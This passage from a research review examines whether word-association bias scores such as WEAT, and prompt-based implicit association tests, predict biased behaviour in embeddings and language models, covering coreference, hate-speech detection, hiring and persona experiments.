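The association of male names with careers and female names with family is almost unchanged after whitening, as are the results for flowers, musical instruments and disease. The evidence on race is weaker than it first seemed. The test with the longer lists of names no longer shows an association in either embedding, and the tests with résumé names show a smaller one. This does not directly overturn the 2017 results for GloVe, because Ono and colleagues used a smaller version of the embedding, trained on 6 billion words instead of 840 billion. They say that their findings do not invalidate earlier work,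 and recommend reporting scores both with and without whitening.

After whitening, the gender association for maths and science remains in GloVe but disappears in word2vec. Whitening improved GloVe's agreement with human similarity ratings on all three tests, but for word2vec it lowered two scores slightly and raised one. It is therefore unclear whether the whitened word2vec results are more accurate than the originals.

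The result for young and old people's names is doubtful even before whitening. Caliskan and colleagues reported a *d* of −0.08 for word2vec vectors trained on Google News, but Ono and colleagues obtained 0.72 from the same collection. The teams may have handled missing words or capital letters differently.

Findings about language models are more doubtful than those about static embeddings. Many debiasing studies judged BERT and GPT-2 by small changes in SEAT scores, which also depend on cosines. Ono and colleagues did not run SEAT, so their results don't show which of those changes are reliable.

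The whitening study also did not test the 0.90 correlation between occupations' gender scores and women's share of the workforce. That finding depends on how occupations compare with one another, so an error that shifts every score equally would not affect it. Such an error would not affect historical trends either, provided that it stays constant over time. It may not have stayed constant in the Japanese study, where Sakai and colleagues found that the quality of their yearly embeddings rose and fell with the amount of text available. They excluded 1999 because quality dropped sharply that year.

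## Whether association scores predict what systems do

Most people encounter word vectors only through what systems do with them, such as which résumé a system ranks first or which post it deletes. Researchers call measures like WEAT intrinsic because they examine only the vectors, and call measures of a finished system's behaviour extrinsic.

Much debiasing research has relied on intrinsic scores alone. This assumes that a higher score goes with more biased behaviour, and that lowering the score makes the behaviour fairer. The first assumption can be true when the second is false. An embedding and the system built on it may learn the same stereotype from similar text, so that the score and the bias in the system's behaviour rise together. Correcting the vectors might still change the behaviour little, because the system has also learned the stereotype from its own training data.

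### Raising and lowering the bias on purpose

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or SEAT, but knew of no earlier research confirming that debiased embeddings lead to fairer systems. They made many versions of the same embeddings with different amounts of bias, built a system on each, and checked whether the systems' behaviour changed with the WEAT effect size.

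They varied the bias in two ways. First, they removed sentences from the training text. Removing some sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" weakens the stereotype, and removing some like "He was a talented housekeeper" strengthens it. Second, they adjusted finished vectors with an algorithm called Attract-Repel. To reduce bias, it moves "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst", and to increase bias it does the reverse. They avoided hard debiasing because they expected it to change WEAT scores without changing what systems do. Gonen and Goldberg had found that it leaves a word's neighbours in place.

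Some of the systems performed coreference resolution, which means working out which person a pronoun refers to. The researchers tested these on WinoBias, a set of sentences that either fit or contradict occupational stereotypes. The other systems detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. For each system, the researchers measured the gap between groups in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are correct) and in recall (the share of true cases that it finds). In hate speech detection, low precision means the system censors harmless posts, and low recall means it misses abuse.

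No correlation held across tasks, languages and embeddings. The clearest was in coreference with word2vec, where more stereotyped embeddings went with moderately larger gaps in both precision and recall. With fastText, there was no significant correlation. FastText builds each word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling, so "childish" shares components with "child" and with other words ending in "ish". Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest this makes the effect of any change harder to predict.

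In English hate speech detection, WEAT scores had no overall relationship with how fairly the systems behaved. For recall, the trend depended on how the researchers changed the scores. Lower scores went with smaller gaps in recall between abuse aimed at men and at women when the researchers adjusted the finished vectors, but with larger gaps when they removed sentences from the training text.

In Spanish, association scores for gender bias did not correlate positively with what systems did in any condition. The team found a positive correlation for bias against migrants in one narrow combination of settings, but thinks it is probably noise. The Spanish tests were also harder to design. The existing translation of WEAT included names such as "Amy", which is uncommon in Spanish and sounds upper-class, and its words for both science and the arts were almost all grammatically feminine. The team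 rewrote the lists and added a test for bias against migrants, but based it on names that Spanish speakers had rated as upper or lower class. Its scores may therefore measure prejudice about class as much as prejudice about migration.

### Measuring the same stereotype in both places

The WEAT tests in that study compare careers with family, and maths or science with the arts, whereas WinoBias is about jobs, such as physician and secretary. Katô and Miyao suspected that this mismatch explained the weak correlations. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, they repeated the English experiments, taking their WEAT target words from the stereotyped jobs in WinoBias and using "he", "him", "she" and "her" as attribute words. For hate speech, they picked words that were unusually common in hateful tweets or in tweets about a particular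 group. They added a comparison between tweets in African American English and tweets in a style associated with White Americans.

They made 45 embeddings with different levels of bias, more than twice as many as the earlier study. The table gives the rank correlation between the WEAT effect size and the gap in the system's F-score. A value of 1 would mean that the embeddings fall in the same order on both measures. Each range covers the three original WEAT tests for gender or for race.

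| Task | word2vec, matched words | word2vec, original WEAT words | fastText, matched words | fastText, original WEAT words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, no grammatical clue | 0.83 | 0.06 to 0.10 | 0.91 | −0.12 to −0.10 |
| Coreference, with a grammatical clue | 0.91 | −0.14 to −0.09 | 0.89 | −0.20 to −0.17 |
| Hate speech, gender | 0.21 | −0.12 to −0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.04 | −0.05 to −0.03 | −0.23 | −0.03 to −0.01 |

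WEAT predicted the coreference gap well with matched words, even in fastText, but the correlation vanished with the original words. This supports the suspicion about mismatched stereotypes, but the two sets of experiments also used different words to alter the embeddings. In the matched experiments, Katô and Miyao altered the embeddings with the same job words they used to measure them. In the comparison experiments, they altered them with words for careers, school subjects and family. The high correlations therefore show that moving "physician" towards "she" changes both the WEAT score for jobs and the system's handling of sentences about physicians, but not that WEAT could rank embeddings that different people had built from different texts.

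Within that limit, the result suggests that lowering the score helps, because when the researchers changed the vectors, the behaviour changed too. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also seem to have been too pessimistic about hard debiasing, which roughly halved the gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences in an earlier coreference experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

Even at a WEAT score of zero, the coreference system was unfair, with an F-score gap of around 0.1. One possible reason is that the system also learns from its own training text, which can contain the same stereotypes about jobs.

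#### Why hate speech is different

Coreference on WinoBias is close to matching job words with pronouns, which is also what WEAT measures. Detecting hate speech depends on the whole tweet, and a hateful word can appear in a tweet that isn't hateful. Katô and Miyao think this difference may explain the weak correlations.

They also point out that a stereotype can push precision and recall in opposite directions. If an embedding places words common in African American English closer to hateful words, a hate speech detector that uses it flags more African American tweets. It catches more of the hateful ones, which raises recall, but also flags more harmless ones, which lowers precision. The F-score, which combines the two, may hardly change.

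The separate figures for precision and recall give this account a little support. All eight correlations, across gender and race and both kinds of embedding, had the predicted sign when the words matched, but only one was significant and the largest was 0.33. There was also little variation to explain, since the racial gap in precision varied by only about 0.025 across the word2vec embeddings, compared with roughly 0.5 for the coreference gap.

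The choice of data matters for language models too. An earlier paper found that one intrinsic score correlated strongly with several extrinsic ones, but it calculated all of them on the same dataset. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) recalculated the intrinsic score on WinoBias, and the correlation disappeared (*r*² = 0.025).

### When the system goes on learning

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed while the systems learned their tasks. Developers who fine-tune a language model usually let its parameters change, so the model can relearn whatever the debiasing removed. For example, if most of the nurses in the training biographies are women, gender helps predict occupation, and training rewards a model for using gender.

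In the LEACE experiment with biographies, about two-thirds of the improvement in fairness disappeared when the researchers retrained the program that predicts occupations from the erased vectors. Fine-tuning BERT itself would leave even more room for bias to return.

Kaneko and Bollegala's inference test on BERT is of little help here, because shuffled word lists produced much of the same improvement.

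The link between a model's intrinsic biases and its behavior may be stronger with prompting, which doesn't change the model's parameters. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (Feng, Fang and Evans, 2026) reports that Sivakumar and colleagues found a strong correlation between a model's intrinsic biases and its biases after prompting, and that no prompt-based debiasing method consistently prevented the transfer.

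Vectors can also contain a bias that does not appear in a model's output. Bommasani and Liang designed a measure of bias and found that GPT-2's vectors amplified biases in its training data, but text sampled from the model did not show this amplification. Debiasing methods generally failed to lower scores on this measure and sometimes raised them.

### Letting the model pair the words

Companies often keep the internal vectors of their language models private, so WEAT can't be run on them. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two word lists but replaces the cosine with the model's answers to prompts. In a typical prompt, the model gets a list of words such as "wedding", "home", "salary" and "office" in random order and has to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. The names are the attribute words and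 the listed words are the target words, although papers that use this test often reverse the labels.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the paper, define the score as:

$$\text{bias}=\frac{J_f}{J_f+J_c}+\frac{B_c}{B_f+B_c}-1$$

*J* is the number of words that the model paired with "Julia", and *B* is the number it paired with "Ben". The subscript *f* stands for family words and *c* for career words. The score is 1 if every pairing fits the stereotype, −1 if every pairing contradicts it, and 0 if there is no preference.

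The paper's worked example does not follow this formula. In the example, Julia receives 3 of the 7 family words and Ben receives 6 of the 7 career words, which gives 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. The formula instead divides by the total number of words each name received, which is 4 for Julia and 10 for Ben, so the result should be 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which reuses the test, describes the version that divides by list length. The two versions agree if each name receives the same number of words. If a model writes "Julia" after every word, the list version gives 0 and the formula divides by zero.

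#### What the models answered

Bai and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Alpaca, two versions of Claude 3 and three sizes of Llama 2 on 21 stereotypes, using about 33,600 prompts. On average, the models' pairings matched 19 of the stereotypes.

Race produced the strongest results. In one answer, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1. The bias was smaller when the prompt used African or Arab names instead of the word "black", and absent for Asian or Hispanic names. For gender, the models moderately associated women with home, the humanities and powerlessness. In a typical answer, GPT-4 assigned five of the seven science subjects to boys and five of the seven humanities to girls, for a score of 0.43. For religion, the tests showed small negative associations.

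GPT-4 showed almost no bias on existing benchmarks. It correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of a set of ambiguous questions designed to invite stereotypes.

Other models have since given similar results. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, in English and Spanish. In most cases, they paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender", but showed no bias when the researchers asked explicitly.

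Forcing a choice makes weak preferences look strong, so the score shows the direction of a preference better than its strength. Suppose a model gives "Julia" a probability of 0.55 after every family word and "Ben" the same probability after every career word. If it always writes the more likely name, it scores 1, just as it would with probabilities of 0.99. Each answer also becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one, so a pattern that starts by chance may continue down the list.

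#### Pairings and decisions

Bai and colleagues wrote a decision task for each word test. In one, the model generates short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, then recommends which should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The score is the share of decisions that disadvantage the marginalised group, and 0.5 means no bias.

The decisions were also biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, but less strongly. The models tended to recommend Black candidates for secretarial jobs and White candidates for executive ones, and to choose men as leaders. They slightly favoured Christians over Muslims and Jews. They refused about 20% of the decision tasks and none of the word tests. Larger models had higher association scores, but decision bias did not vary consistently with model size, so comparing models gives only limited support for using association scores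 to predict decision bias.

The main evidence that word pairings predict decisions comes only from GPT-4. In the 2024 version of their paper, Bai and colleagues found that each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. For example, a 50% chance of such a decision at a score of 0 would rise to about 73% at a score of 1.

However, GPT-4 performed both tasks in the same prompt, so its word pairings were part of the input when it produced the decision. A model that has just written "wedding – Julia" may give Julia the wedding workshop because of that pairing. The correlation does not show that a word test from one conversation would predict decisions in another.

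The pairings also predicted decisions better than an embedding-based score did. But that score came from text-embedding-3-small, a separate OpenAI model, and GPT-4's own vectors might have predicted them better. The two kinds of score correlated at 0.36 across individual prompts and at 0.72 when the team averaged the prompts by category.

Much of the bias depended on making the model choose between two people. When the prompt described one person and asked for a yes or no, GPT-4 agreed 91% of the time that female students should study science, and 100% of the time that they should study the humanities. The word test also has the model choose between two groups, so it probably predicts rankings of candidates better than judgements about one applicant at a time.

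In a statistics blog post, *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, Jessica (2024) argues that such results should not be surprising. Fine-tuning changes how a model responds to the kinds of prompt it covers, and there will always be other prompts that bring out the old associations. There is also no agreed population of prompts to sample from, so researchers can often find a setting with a large effect. Jessica suggests giving more weight to tasks people are likely to use, such as ranking résumés, and comparing the model with whatever would otherwise do the job. This seems right for the workshop example, which few people would type, while the hiring tasks are closer to real use.

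### A score from word probabilities

Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, returned to measuring associations inside the model, but with probabilities instead of cosines. Their Relative Probability Association Metric inserts a word such as "man" into the template "These words are associated: man and", and reads off the score *z* that the model gives each possible next word. It then converts the scores for the words on the opposing lists, *C*, into shares that add up to 1:

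$$p(v,t)=\frac{e^{z(v,t)}}{\sum_{u\in C}e^{z(u,t)}}$$

Here *t* is the inserted word, and *v* is the word whose association with *t* the researchers are measuring. Suppose the scores are 2 for "math", 1 for "algebra", 1 for "poetry" and 0 for "art". The shares are then 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07, and the average for the two maths words minus the average for the two arts words is 0.23. The rest of the calculation follows WEAT, with these shares in place of cosines.

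Hodel and colleagues tested GPT-2 and two versions of Mistral 7B and found all ten original WEAT associations in all three models. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the tests include no pair of lists that should show no association, and because the team had refined its templates on GPT-2 using some of the same human data and word lists.

The more relevant experiment compared the scores with the models' output. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral rated the pleasantness of 398 words from one to five, and its ratings correlated at 0.73 with RPAM's pleasantness scores. The team also used RPAM scores to label phrases from the film reviews as positive or negative, then compared these labels with the models' own. The F-score was 0.74 for the ordinary version of Mistral and 0.92 for a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on such reviews.

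These results show that probabilities inside a model can predict some of its answers. But human ratings of the same words had a correlation of 0.89 with Mistral's ratings, higher than RPAM's. The comparison with output used mostly ordinary words and film reviews, not social groups. A measure that predicts whether a model will call a film review positive may not predict whether it will recommend a Black applicant. Hodel and colleagues did not alter any association to see whether the output changed, so the experiment provides no evidence that the associations cause the output. RPAM also requires access to word probabilities, which some companies do not provide.

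### Job advertisements and hiring scores

In a test closer to a real application, Kitahara and Yamaguchi had six open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters act as recruiters and rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. The candidates' profiles differed only in gender or race. Half of the 40 advertisements in the gender experiment used "agentic" words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and half used "communal" words such as "supportive".

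Women scored 6.72 on average for agentic advertisements and 7.53 for communal ones, a significant difference. Men scored 6.85 and 7.11, a difference that was not significant. Most of the contrast comes from the models recommending communal jobs more strongly to women, who scored 0.42 above men for those jobs and only 0.13 below men for agentic ones. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, however, describe the result as a penalty for women in agentic jobs.

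The race experiment compared advertisements that used inclusive language with versions that emphasised "cultural fit", polish and tradition.

| Candidate | Inclusive wording | "Cultural fit" wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |

Scores fell most for Black candidates, but White candidates had the lowest average with either wording. The other groups' scores fell further partly because they started higher. The exception was Mistral, which scored candidates of other races 1.27 points below White candidates with the "cultural fit" wording.

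Kitahara and Yamaguchi also ran WEAT, with whole job titles or descriptions in place of the target words. Agentic advertisements were closer to male words than communal advertisements were, with effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45. The researchers call these scores "indirect representational evidence", since they came from two embedding models and not from the six models that acted as recruiters.

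The researchers changed the advertisements and kept the candidates the same, so the wording must have caused the change in scores. In a follow-up, the effect on women's scores remained when the researchers gave the models only the description, without the job title. But nobody measured or altered the associations inside the recruiting models, so the WEAT results cannot show that those associations produced the scores. The profiles also contained little besides the gender or race label, which probably gave the label more influence than it would have in a full résumé.

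### Changing the model's persona

Feng and colleagues tested whether instructions to adopt a personality make a model fairer. They told GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as someone high or low in one of six traits, such as agreeableness or honesty. They then measured bias in multiple-choice questions, in open-ended writing and in the word test from Bai and colleagues.

In the writing task, each model continued sentences about people from different groups, and a program scored how positive the continuations were. If *μᵢ* is the average for group *i* and there are *K* groups, the gap is the average difference between pairs of groups:

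$$\text{gap}=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}|\mu_i-\mu_j|$$

The personas often changed the overall tone of the continuations, but usually by roughly the same amount for each group, so the gap between groups stayed about the same. It changed by more than sampling error would explain in only a small minority of 144 comparisons. GPT-4o-mini's racial gap narrowed by 0.11 with an agreeable persona, and its religious gap widened by about 0.10 with personas based on emotionality.

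The study's subtitle calls this redistributing bias, but the evidence comes mostly from GPT-4o-mini, since the other two models had one reliable change each. With 144 comparisons at the 95% level, about seven would appear reliable by chance. A safer conclusion is that the personas did not consistently reduce the gaps. On the multiple-choice questions, they left the remaining bias in place or increased it.

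On the word test, the three models started with average scores of 0.98, 1.00 and 0.93, and most personas did not change them. Feng and colleagues point out that scores this close to the maximum could have fallen a long way. But they had each model give its single most likely answer, so a persona could reduce the probability of a stereotyped pairing from 0.99 to 0.55 without changing the score. The word test also works by prompting the model, so it does not directly measure what the model has stored.

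In the experiment, the persona prompts changed the models' tone but barely changed their word pairings, as measured by the association scores. The experiment therefore cannot show whether changing the associations would make the models' other answers fairer.
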